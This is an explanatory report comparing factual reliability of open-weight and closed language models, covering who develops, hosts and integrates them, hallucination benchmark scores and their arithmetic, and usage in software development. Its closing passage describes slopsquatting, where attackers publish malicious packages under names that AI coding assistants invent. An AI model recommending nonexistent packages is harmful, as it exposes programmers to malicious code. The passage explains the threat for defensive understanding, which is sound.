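# Factual reliability in open-weight and closed AI models, and who is responsible when they are deployed

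## What separates open-weight from closed models, and who stands between a model and its user?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of writing, which produces a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that govern nearly everything the program does. Some developers publish this file, so anyone can download and run the model, which is then called *open-weight*. Others sell access to a *closed* model and keep the file on their own machines or those of a few licensed cloud companies.

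Both kinds of model *hallucinate*, meaning they present false statements as fact, such as describing a court case that never happened. The company that trained a closed model usually also runs it, but several others may have handled an open-weight model before it reaches the user, and any of them may have changed something. That situation is now common. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, a software company whose gateway passes customers' requests on to many different models. Open-weight models handled 7% of that traffic in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Vercel's customers are probably not typical, because they chose a service that makes switching models easy.

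### What a developer publishes

To answer a question, the program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and runs those numbers through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. This produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The information a model can reproduce about the capital of Mongolia, for example, is spread over a great many weights. The file contains no list of facts that someone could correct the way an editor corrects an encyclopedia entry.

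Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone may download it, but few can run it, because even at one byte per parameter the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Most downloads are of much smaller models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reports that among models of known size on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those over 100 billion for 1%.

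Open-weight and open-source models are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build a fully open model family, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can replicate the model. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had trouble extending it to AI. The software definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, but *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that nobody had a clear answer to what that form would be for an AI system. The OSI decided to ask for the settings and weights, the complete code, and enough detail about the training data for others to understand and re-create that data, as summarized in OODA Loop's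 *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition*.

The OSI's definition requires developers to share details about their training data, but not the data themselves. Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) objects to allowing secret training data, because the data play the role in a neural network that source code plays in ordinary software. This objection is serious for factual reliability because, without the data, an outsider cannot tell whether a model picked up a false statement from its training text or made it up. Most developers do not meet even the OSI's standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for.

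Some models are fully open. A current example is Apertus 1.5, built by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* lists its training data, code, weights and methods as all documented and reproducible. The model has 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, both far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Apertus is also open-weight, since anyone can download it and the term covers models with and without public data. Other models fall in between. Lambert's example is Nvidia's Nemotron family, for which the company has released much but not all of the data.

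Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current closed model. Its customers can only send it text and receive text back.

Some published models also come with restrictions on their use. Lambert distinguishes permissive licences, such as those of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, from custom licences that impose conditions. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, need a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold. Courts have tested few of these terms.

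### Who stands in between

The *developer* is the organisation that trained the original model. A *fine-tuner* takes an existing model, the *base model*, and trains it further, for example on a company's own code. The process and the resulting model are both called a *fine-tune*. A *host* runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. An *integrator* builds a model into a product or service for others. The *user* is whoever reads the answer.

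Many developers and hobbyists fine-tune models. They have built more than 170,000 on Qwen alone, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). A host can be a nonprofit, such as Public AI, which serves Apertus 1.5 to the public. Other businesses act mainly as intermediaries. Hugging Face stores more than 3 million models for download, and OpenRouter connects customers to hundreds of models from dozens of suppliers through a single interface, according to Gillin.

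One company can hold several of these positions. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company trained Kimi K3, trained it further to make K3.1 Pro, and offered the result in its own apps, coding product and paid service before publishing the weights. A programmer using the coding product therefore deals only with Moonshot, even though the model is open-weight. A company's position matters more than whether the model is open-weight or closed, because each position lets a company see and control different things.

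| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Training data, its own tests and, unless a contract or a cloud arrangement prevents it, requests and answers | Weights, filters, search, standing instructions | The model, for one customer or for everyone |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Training data and its own tests; requests only on its own service | The next version | Its own service, but no copy that others hold |
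| Fine-tuner | The base model's weights and its own training examples; seldom the original data | The weights of its version | Further distribution of its version |
| Host | Requests and answers that pass through its machines | Numerical precision, serving software, default settings | Its own copy |
| Integrator | What users ask and what the product replies | Choice of model, instructions, documents, tools, checks on answers | The feature or the whole product |
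| User | The answer, and whatever sources the product displays | The question, and how far to check the reply | Their own use |

A developer can't shut off every copy of a model after publishing its weights, so it has to take any preventive measures before release. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Some developers have tried to retain control by contract. Lambert points out that the terms for Google's Gemma 1 to 3 allow Google to restrict use of the models remotely. Google can't enforce this remotely on a disconnected machine, but it could complain and perhaps sue. For Gemma 4, Google replaced the custom terms with a standard permissive licence.

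### One question, two routes

When a programmer asks a closed developer's own assistant which library to use for reading an unusual file format, the question goes to the developer's service. Software there adds standing instructions, may run a web search and add the results to the question, and may filter the text before and after the model processes it. It may also use a fallback. Mozilla notes that the benchmark scores it cites for two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks. Anyone who tests a closed service is therefore testing the whole system, and cannot be sure how much of a correct answer came from the model's weights.

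Suppose instead that the assistant is the product of a small company that builds on an open-weight model. The question goes first to that company's servers, where the integrator's software adds its own instructions and perhaps some files from the programmer's project. It then goes to a host, possibly through a router such as OpenRouter, and the host runs its copy of the weights. That copy may be a fine-tune, and the host may have applied *quantization*, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes makes it less accurate. Any search or filter along the way is one that the integrator or the host added. The original developer doesn't see any of the exchange.

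Suppose an integrator has built a coding assistant on a fine-tuned open-weight model, and an outside host runs it. The assistant recommends a software package that does not exist (a *package hallucination*), and the programmer tries to install it.

### After release

If the assistant had run on a closed service, the developer might have noticed the false answers, because it could have searched its logs for questions that kept producing them and collected complaints. Zero data retention, a promise not to store customers' text, can limit this, and Mozilla lists it among the things that closed services package by default. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed labs will also train their models directly on user feedback. Moonshot could do the same with traffic on its own service, but not with traffic on services run by others.

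A closed developer can also change the model without asking. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability, lists the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately, at about 126 and 122 points. The margins of error overlap, so the scores do not establish that the later version was worse. But because there was more than one version, saying that a product used "GPT-4" did not identify its model precisely. Developers reduce this problem by selling dated versions, which stay the same until the developer retires them. Filters, search and standing instructions can still change, and an integrator may find out only when its own tests start to fail.

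A closed developer that discovers a serious fault can withdraw the model from every customer the same afternoon. It can also withdraw a model for commercial reasons, and an integrator that has spent months testing a product on that model must then start again.

An integrator that keeps a copy of an open-weight model can test it this year and run exactly the same weights in five years. If an answer from the model leads to a death, an investigator can ask the same weights the same question again. But the model's faults also remain until somebody notices that the developer has published a better version, downloads it, tests it and replaces the old one. A closed service does this work for its customers. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, 24% of 1,411 respondents named ongoing maintenance and updates as a challenge of using open models, and 23% named the complexity of deployment, hosting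 or scaling.

Outsiders can also inspect open weights in ways that a closed service rarely permits. They can see the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer, trace its internal computations, or ask the same question ten thousand times with settings they choose. They can learn a good deal this way about how a model goes wrong, but seldom where a particular falsehood came from, because that requires the training data. The American institute Ai2 publishes the training data for its fully open models, and its paper *Olmo 3* advertises full traceability back to that data.

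Finally, whoever holds the weights can run the model where no one else can watch it, alter it or cut it off. Mozilla's chief technology officer describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. An online service would be useless to them, but if the diagnosis is wrong, no one who built or supplied the model will see the error.

### Three kinds of factual reliability

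A model's reliability is at least three quantities, though people speak of it as one. A failure in any of them could have produced the assistant's imaginary package.

*Recall* is the ability to produce a true answer from the weights alone, without a document or search to help. *Abstention* means declining to answer or admitting not to know, which a reliable model does when recall would fail. A model can be better at one and worse at the other. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B answers 50, gets 40 right, and says it does not know the rest. Model A recalls more, but it also makes 40 false statements, while Model B makes 10. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false statement would do, so a quiz player would choose Model A and a pharmacist should choose Model B. A model that always abstains would make no false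 statements, but it would be useless.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a model's answer reflects a document supplied with the question. If a contract requires 30 days' notice and the model's summary gives 60, the summary is unfaithful, however much law the model can recall. A small model with poor recall may still do well, because the answer is in the document. A faithful answer can still be wrong, because a model that follows an outdated manual will repeat the manual's errors.

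The coding assistant's model may have been unable to recall a suitable package and produced a plausible name when it should have abstained. Or the integrator may have supplied a list of approved packages that the model did not follow. These failures call for different remedies. The developer's training largely determines what a model can recall, a fine-tuner can make it more or less likely to abstain through later training, and only the integrator can decide whether to supply a list.

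The usual comparisons of open-weight and closed models measure general capability, so they do not show any of this. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

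Capability and factual reliability are different measurements. A capability index averages over many skills, so a developer can raise it by making a model better at programming, even if the model still invents answers as often as before. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also varies by capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its estimates, puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

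## How large is the reliability gap, and does openness explain it?

Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly three or four months in general capability, but the gap in factual reliability looks larger. Raschka measured the capability lag with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which also runs AA-Omniscience, a test that combines recall and abstention in one score between −100 and 100. In April 2026 the three leading open-weight models scored between −10 and +6 on this test, and the three leading closed models scored between +20 and +33. Publishing a model's weights does not change them, so publication cannot have lowered the open-weight models' scores. Size, timing and training are more likely causes, but existing tests do not separate their effects well.

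### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model, wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question was meant to be one that only an expert in the field could answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

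The model being tested has no search engine or documents. It is instructed to give only the answer or say clearly that it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then grades the reply. On a question about coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

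Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones, and *a* the number of questions on which the model abstained. The two main measures are then:

- index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and gives nothing for the rest. A model therefore scores 0 if it answers every question and gets half of them right, or if it refuses every question. At launch, only three of the 36 models in the table scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth.

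The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right. It is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. A model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five incorrectly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers were false. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong equals its hallucination rate multiplied by one minus its accuracy (the share of all questions it answers correctly).

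The test has several limits. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit GPT-5's own family of models. They tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard, so the scores do not measure how often a model is wrong about ordinary matters. The grading is also strict. A model that gives a software version as "1.5" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "1.5.0".

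Chance affects the scores less. Repeated runs of a sample of models hardly changed them. Treating the 6,000 questions as a random sample of all such questions gives a typical index score a margin of error of about two points either way.

### The scores since April 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared three open-weight models released in the same week of April with the three leading closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored −10, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro +4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 +6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored +20, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 +26 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview +33. The 2-point difference between MiMo and Kimi could be chance, but the 14-point difference between Kimi and GPT-5.5 is too large to be.

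The same six models were much closer on the company's general index, where the open-weight models scored 52 to 54 and the closed ones 57 to 60. The AA-Omniscience scale is twice as wide, so the scores are not directly comparable, but doubling the general gap still gives only 6 to 16 points. On AA-Omniscience, the best open-weight model was 27 points behind the best closed one. A buyer who used the general index to choose a model for factual work would have greatly underestimated the difference.

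Moonshot's next model narrowed the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of +18 in July, two points below GPT-5.5's April score.

Later figures need more care because the test changed twice. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers, which raised some scores slightly. This probably explains why Kimi K2.5 scored −11 in January (Artificial Analysis, 2026) but −7 in a later Artificial Analysis comparison. Kimi K3 scored 20 in that comparison. Artificial Analysis gave scores of 44 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 43 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, apparently on the same original question set. K3 therefore trailed the leading closed model by 24 points, although both closed models are newer.

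In October the company replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, and the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The three highest scores in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* belong to closed models: 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

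The 34-point difference between K3's 20 and Gemini's 54 does not measure the gap between them, because the scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Most models scored lower on version 1.1 than on the original, but Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46, so no fixed adjustment converts one version's scores into the other's.

### Fewer right answers and fewer false ones

Because the index combines right and wrong answers in one number, a model with a lower score may still make fewer false statements, as with Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5.

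Kimi K2.6 answered 33% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 39%, which means it gave a false answer to 39% of the remaining questions, or about 26% of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 for GPT-5.5. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so GPT-5.5 must have been wrong on about 37% of all questions. It did not get 43% right, so its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86%.

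The same arithmetic works for any model with two published figures. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions on the original version, before the grader changed in August.

| Model | Weights | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Published index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 33 | 44 | 23 | −11 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Open | 23 | 19 | 58 | +4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 33 | 26 | 41 | +6 |
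| Kimi K3 | Open | 46 | 28 | 26 | +18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57 | 37 | 6 | +20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 46 | 20 | 34 | +26 |

The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 14 points below GPT-5.5 but made about 11 fewer false statements per 100 questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false statement does compared with the benefit of a right answer. Suppose a right answer counts as 1 and a false one as −*k*. Kimi K2.6 then totals 33 − 26*k* per 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 totals 57 − 37*k*. The totals are equal when *k* is about 2.2, and Kimi K2.6 is the better choice when *k* is higher.

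This favours Kimi K2.6 less than it appears to. When *k* is 2.2, both totals are well below zero, so on questions this hard a user would do better to consult neither model. Kimi K2.6 also makes fewer false statements only because it answers fewer questions. Leaving partial answers aside, it answered 59 in every 100, while GPT-5.5, which recalls more, answered 94. If GPT-5.5 had given only 59 of those 94 answers, picked at random, it would have got about 36 right and 23 wrong, which is better than Kimi K2.6 on both counts. If it could identify its doubtful answers even slightly better than chance, it could have done better still by withholding them.

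Claude Opus 4.7, another closed model, gave more right answers and fewer false ones than Kimi K2.6, so it is the better choice at any value of *k*. Comparing one open-weight model with one closed model can therefore give either result, depending on the pair chosen.

Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.7 are a more informative pair because each answered about 46% of the questions correctly. K3 gave false answers to about 28% and Opus 4.7 to about 20%, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from what each did when it could not produce the right answer. K3's improvement over K2.6 came entirely from recall. Its index rose by 12 points, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%, and it made slightly more false statements per 100 questions than K2.6.

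Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its general index as two separate parts, with accuracy weighted at 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. With those weights, the April figures would contribute 6.35 points for Kimi K2.6 and 6.40 for GPT-5.5, so the 14-point gap that another formula gives for the same answers almost disappears.

### Other tests find smaller differences

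A 2026 audit of citations produced by language models found almost no difference in the mean fabrication rate between open-weight models (41.3%) and closed ones (42.3%). Rates varied widely within each group, so adding or dropping a few models could reverse the one-point difference, and it is no reason to prefer either kind. Someone who needs real references would learn more from the rate for the particular model they plan to use.

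KGHaluBench, another hallucination test, does find a gap. Large open-weight models reached 48.32% accuracy and closed models 55.94%, a difference of 7.62 percentage points. The open-weight group contains only large models, so the result provides little evidence about the small ones that make up most downloads. The gap also does not establish that the closed models hallucinate less, because it is a gap in accuracy, and a model can have high accuracy and still make many false statements, as GPT-5.5 does.

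These results are compatible with those of AA-Omniscience, although producing a genuine citation is a different task from recalling a fact, and the three tests did not use the same models or measures. Together, the tests suggest that closed models are better at recall, but that any advantage in avoiding false statements depends much more on the individual model.

### Does openness cause the gap?

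Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3 in July on Moonshot's own service, before Moonshot had published the weights, so K3 was in effect a closed model when it scored +18. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* now lists the weights as available for download. If the published file is the one Moonshot was already running, publishing it did not change what the model could recall or when it abstained. Hosts and fine-tuners may alter an open-weight model later, but that would not explain a gap that already exists in the developer's own version.

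Openness could still affect reliability indirectly. A company that plans to give its weights away may have less money to spend on training, or may see less of what users ask. Those would be differences between companies, so a test for their effects would have to rule out the other ways the companies and their models differ.

If the leading closed models are mostly larger than the open-weight ones, size explains some of the gap in recall. Jackson and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of parameters for open-weight models, and the larger models clearly recalled more. They could not do the same for closed models, whose developers seldom disclose their sizes. One exception is Grok 4, which Elon Musk said has 3 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The Kimi models also fit an effect of size. Accuracy rose from 33% for K2.6, which has 1 trillion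 parameters, to 46% for K3, which has 2.8 trillion, although Moonshot surely changed other things as well.

Size explains false statements much less well. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and that Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better index score than models of similar or larger size. In April the largest of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the lowest score. MiniCPM5-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate on the original version, at 1%. It must have answered at most 1% of the questions wrongly, which for a model that small almost certainly means it declined to answer nearly all of them.

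**Release date.** When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the best of the 36 models was the closed Claude 4.1 Opus, which scored +4.8. Five months later, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored +6, which would have led the original table. By then the best closed model had reached +33, so a comparison on any one date shows a large gap in points even if open-weight models are only months behind. Newer training data can't explain much of the improvement, because fewer than 2% of the original questions concern facts first available in 2025.

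Comparing the newest open-weight and closed models is reasonable for someone who has to choose one today. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of openness, because the models may have been released several months apart, and the top score rose by 28 points in five months.

**Training to abstain.** Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 come close to a controlled comparison. The same company made both, both are open-weight, and both use 32 billion of their 1 trillion parameters at a time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 65% for K2.5 to 39% for K2.6. The published figures imply that accuracy stayed at about 33%. The index rose by 17 points, from −11 to +6, almost entirely because K2.6 abstained on questions that K2.5 would have answered incorrectly. This gain is larger than the 14-point gap between K2.6 and GPT-5.5.

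Moonshot could therefore change the score a great deal without adding parameters or withholding the weights. Something in the training must have changed, though the scores do not show what.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, think that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. On a test that counts only right answers, guessing gains 0.1 points on average and abstaining gains nothing. On AA-Omniscience, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, because a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one. A developer that trains mainly to improve accuracy scores will tend to produce a model that guesses, whether or not it plans to release the weights.

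A model's tendency to guess rather than abstain seems to depend on its developer. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% at the high reasoning setting, and GPT-5.5 had 86%. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored well for general capability but badly on the index, because it also hallucinated often. Anthropic's closed models abstained much more readily. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. The hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both closed models, differ by 50 percentage points.

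In April 2026 the ten leading open-weight models on the general index all came from Chinese companies, and the three leading closed models came from American ones, so comparing open-weight with closed models also meant comparing Chinese models with American ones. The test questions are in English, and many concern subjects like American case law. An example in the grading instructions asks which Arkansas county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 court case. Chinese developers may have had less reason to include such material in their training data. If so, a test built from Chinese-language sources would show a smaller gap, or a gap in the other direction.

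All three closed models in the April comparison scored higher than all three open-weight ones. If the labels "open" and "closed" were assigned to the six scores at random, this would happen one time in 20, so it is only limited evidence of a difference. The 6,000 questions do not strengthen that evidence, because they make each model's score more precise without adding any more models. The six models were also the leaders of their groups, so we can infer little from them about the average model of either kind.

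The order was less tidy in the original results. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, already an old model, scored higher than the closed Grok 4 Fast. The order also varied by subject. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital or a law firm would need results for its own subject, and Jackson and colleagues caution that the 600 questions published from the original set are too few to provide them.

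Many current models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3*, K3 scores 44 for general capability at its highest setting and 30 at its lowest, and GPT-6 Astra scores 53 and 46. K3 trails by 2 points when it runs at its highest setting and GPT-6 Astra at its lowest, and by 23 points when the settings are reversed. The effect on factual reliability could be larger or smaller, but a comparison that leaves out the settings is hard to interpret.

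Artificial Analysis also labels its results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 as including a fallback, meaning that another model may handle some requests. Those scores therefore apply to a whole service rather than to one set of weights.

AA-Omniscience tests both open-weight and closed models without search, so search does not explain its results. Search could explain why closed models seem more reliable in everyday use, if a user compares a closed assistant that searches the web with downloaded weights that run without tools. Most of that difference may come from the search engine, which an integrator could connect to either model.

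A model with poor recall can be good at using search results. Kimi K2.5 scored below zero on AA-Omniscience but 78% on a test of extracting and combining information from long documents, and K3 scored 89% on the same test. But a model still needs some recall to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about an "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that does not know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and accurately report what it finds about the wrong subject.

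Raschka similarly points out that we cannot tell from a difference in scores on Artificial Analysis' general index which design choice caused it, because training data, later training, tools, reasoning settings and the computing power used for each answer all affect the scores.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether developers that publish their weights train less reliable models, a researcher would need to compare open-weight and closed models that are otherwise similar. A good study would pair models from the same developer, such as Google's Gemma and Gemini or OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT models, with similar release dates and, where the developer discloses them, similar sizes. It would need many pairs, since two or three could reflect the habits of particular companies. Both models in a pair would have to answer the same version of the questions, with the same instructions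 and grader, and with search for both or neither. The open-weight models should run at the precision their developers intended, because a host's changes could otherwise look like a fault in the weights.

The study should also compare how often models make false statements when they answer the same share of questions. One way is to ask each model how confident it is in each answer, rank the answers by confidence, and count the errors among the top 30%, then the top 60%, and so on. This would distinguish a model that knows little from one that knows a good deal but guesses too readily.

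A company choosing a model for a product should instead compare complete products that cost the same, testing them on the questions its own users ask. It has no reason to correct for size, release date or country, because a model's reliability affects its product whatever the cause. In April the three leading open-weight models cost between half and one-sixth as much as closed models of comparable general capability, and a company could spend the savings on search or on checking the answers.

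## How are open models used in software development, and what do their errors do there?

Most factual errors are hard to count outside a test, but invented software package names are easy to check because a package either exists or it doesn't. In a 2024 test, open-weight models invented package names about four times as often as closed models. A repeat of the test in 2026 found no such gap between a large open-weight model and closed models, although small open-weight models still do much worse. The harm from invented names depends on who programs with which models and what happens after a model suggests a name.

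### Who programs with open-weight models?

The largest body of evidence comes from the model router OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic and found that open-weight models handled about a third of that traffic by late 2025. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not see the requests themselves. They used topic labels that OpenRouter's software assigned to about 0.25% of requests, based on at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Role-play, such as interactive stories and games, made up about 52% of the open-weight tokens, and programming came second.

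Programming made up a larger share of the traffic to closed models than to open-weight ones. Across all models, it grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. If open-weight models handled a third of all tokens, and 52% of that third was role-play, then programming on open-weight models was at most 16% of all tokens. Closed models would then have handled at least two-thirds of the programming. This bound is rough because the percentages cover slightly different periods, but Aubakirova and colleagues also report that closed models did most of the coding.

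Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's traffic has grown a great deal since then. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis of OpenRouter's public rankings, puts it at 69.1% in the latest week before 2 June. That figure covers only the models that the rankings list by name. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that Chinese open-weight models alone have grown from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than 50%.

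Neither figure separates programming from role-play. OpenRouter's chief operating officer told Dataconomy that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by reading files, writing code and running commands. Since agents do a lot of programming, open-weight models probably do a larger share of it than they did in 2025, but we can't tell from the remark how much larger.

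The share of tokens can differ greatly from the share of users or of important work. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests routinely contain more than 20,000 input tokens, while the average across all requests is about 6,000. One busy customer can also move the totals. The researchers attribute a May 2025 spike in tool use mostly to a single large account.

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 36% of the tokens on the company's gateway in July but accounted for only 8.6% of spending. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. These figures cover only four open-weight developers and value every request at the developer's list price. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*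 (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens in June, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production that month.

Vercel thinks buyers first decide what quality a task needs and then look for the cheapest model that meets it. If so, companies may be sending bulk work to cheap open-weight models and paying more for closed ones where mistakes would be serious. Spending is a poor measure of a task's importance, though, because a company can run an important task on a cheap model.

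Data from gateways and routers also leave out anyone who runs a model privately, such as a bank that keeps Qwen on its own servers or a hobbyist with a small model on a laptop. OpenRouter's traffic has been moving away from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, yet models with fewer than 1 billion make up most of Hugging Face's downloads. OpenRouter's data also leave out programmers who pay Anthropic directly for Claude, so counting the missing traffic could raise or lower the open-weight share.

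In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their own applications. These developers are integrators or work for integrators, and the survey doesn't cover programmers who only use a coding assistant. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of them used open-weight models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

Many of these developers were still experimenting. Of those using open-weight models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Multiplying these rates by the share of developers who used each type gives about 40% of all the developers with an open-weight model in production and 45% with a closed one. So although more developers used open-weight models, slightly fewer had them in production.

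Developers in the survey who used open-weight models rarely named the models' performance as a difficulty. They more often named the work and cost of running them, so unreliable answers do not seem to be their main problem. However, the survey could miss some of the people with the strongest complaints, because a developer who found an open-weight model inaccurate and gave it up would no longer count as a user.

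The production rate for closed models rises from 54% in small businesses to 73% in the largest companies, while the rate for open-weight models rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData infers that a lack of money or in-house expertise is not what holds open-weight models back, since large companies have more of both. Large companies may also find it easier to buy a closed model through a cloud supplier they already use.

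JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents*. In May to July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly. About 39% used Anthropic's Claude Code, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% OpenAI's Codex, 12% Cursor and 7% the open-source agent OpenCode. JetBrains sells programming tools, but it weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide rather than its own customers.

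These figures are for tools, and a tool's name doesn't show which model it uses. An open-source agent can send its requests to a closed model, and a commercial product can contain an open-weight one, as Cursor's Composer 2 does. A programmer may therefore depend on an open-weight model without having chosen one.

### How an invented package becomes a security problem

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Python programmers get them mainly from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, counts about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. A programmer can install any package with one command. Anyone with an email address can publish one, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

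If an assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist, the install command fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. Joseph Spracklen, who led the first large study of the problem, told Castañeda in *UTSA researchers investigate AI threats in software development* that almost everyone the team had talked to had noticed this happen but had not considered how someone could exploit it.

If someone publishes a package under the invented name, the same command will succeed and install whatever that person uploaded. Malicious code in the package can run on the programmer's machine and may end up in the product they are building. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*, after the older practice of *typosquatting*, in which attackers register common misspellings of popular packages. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the victim's computer, but does need the model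 to suggest the same name to other people.

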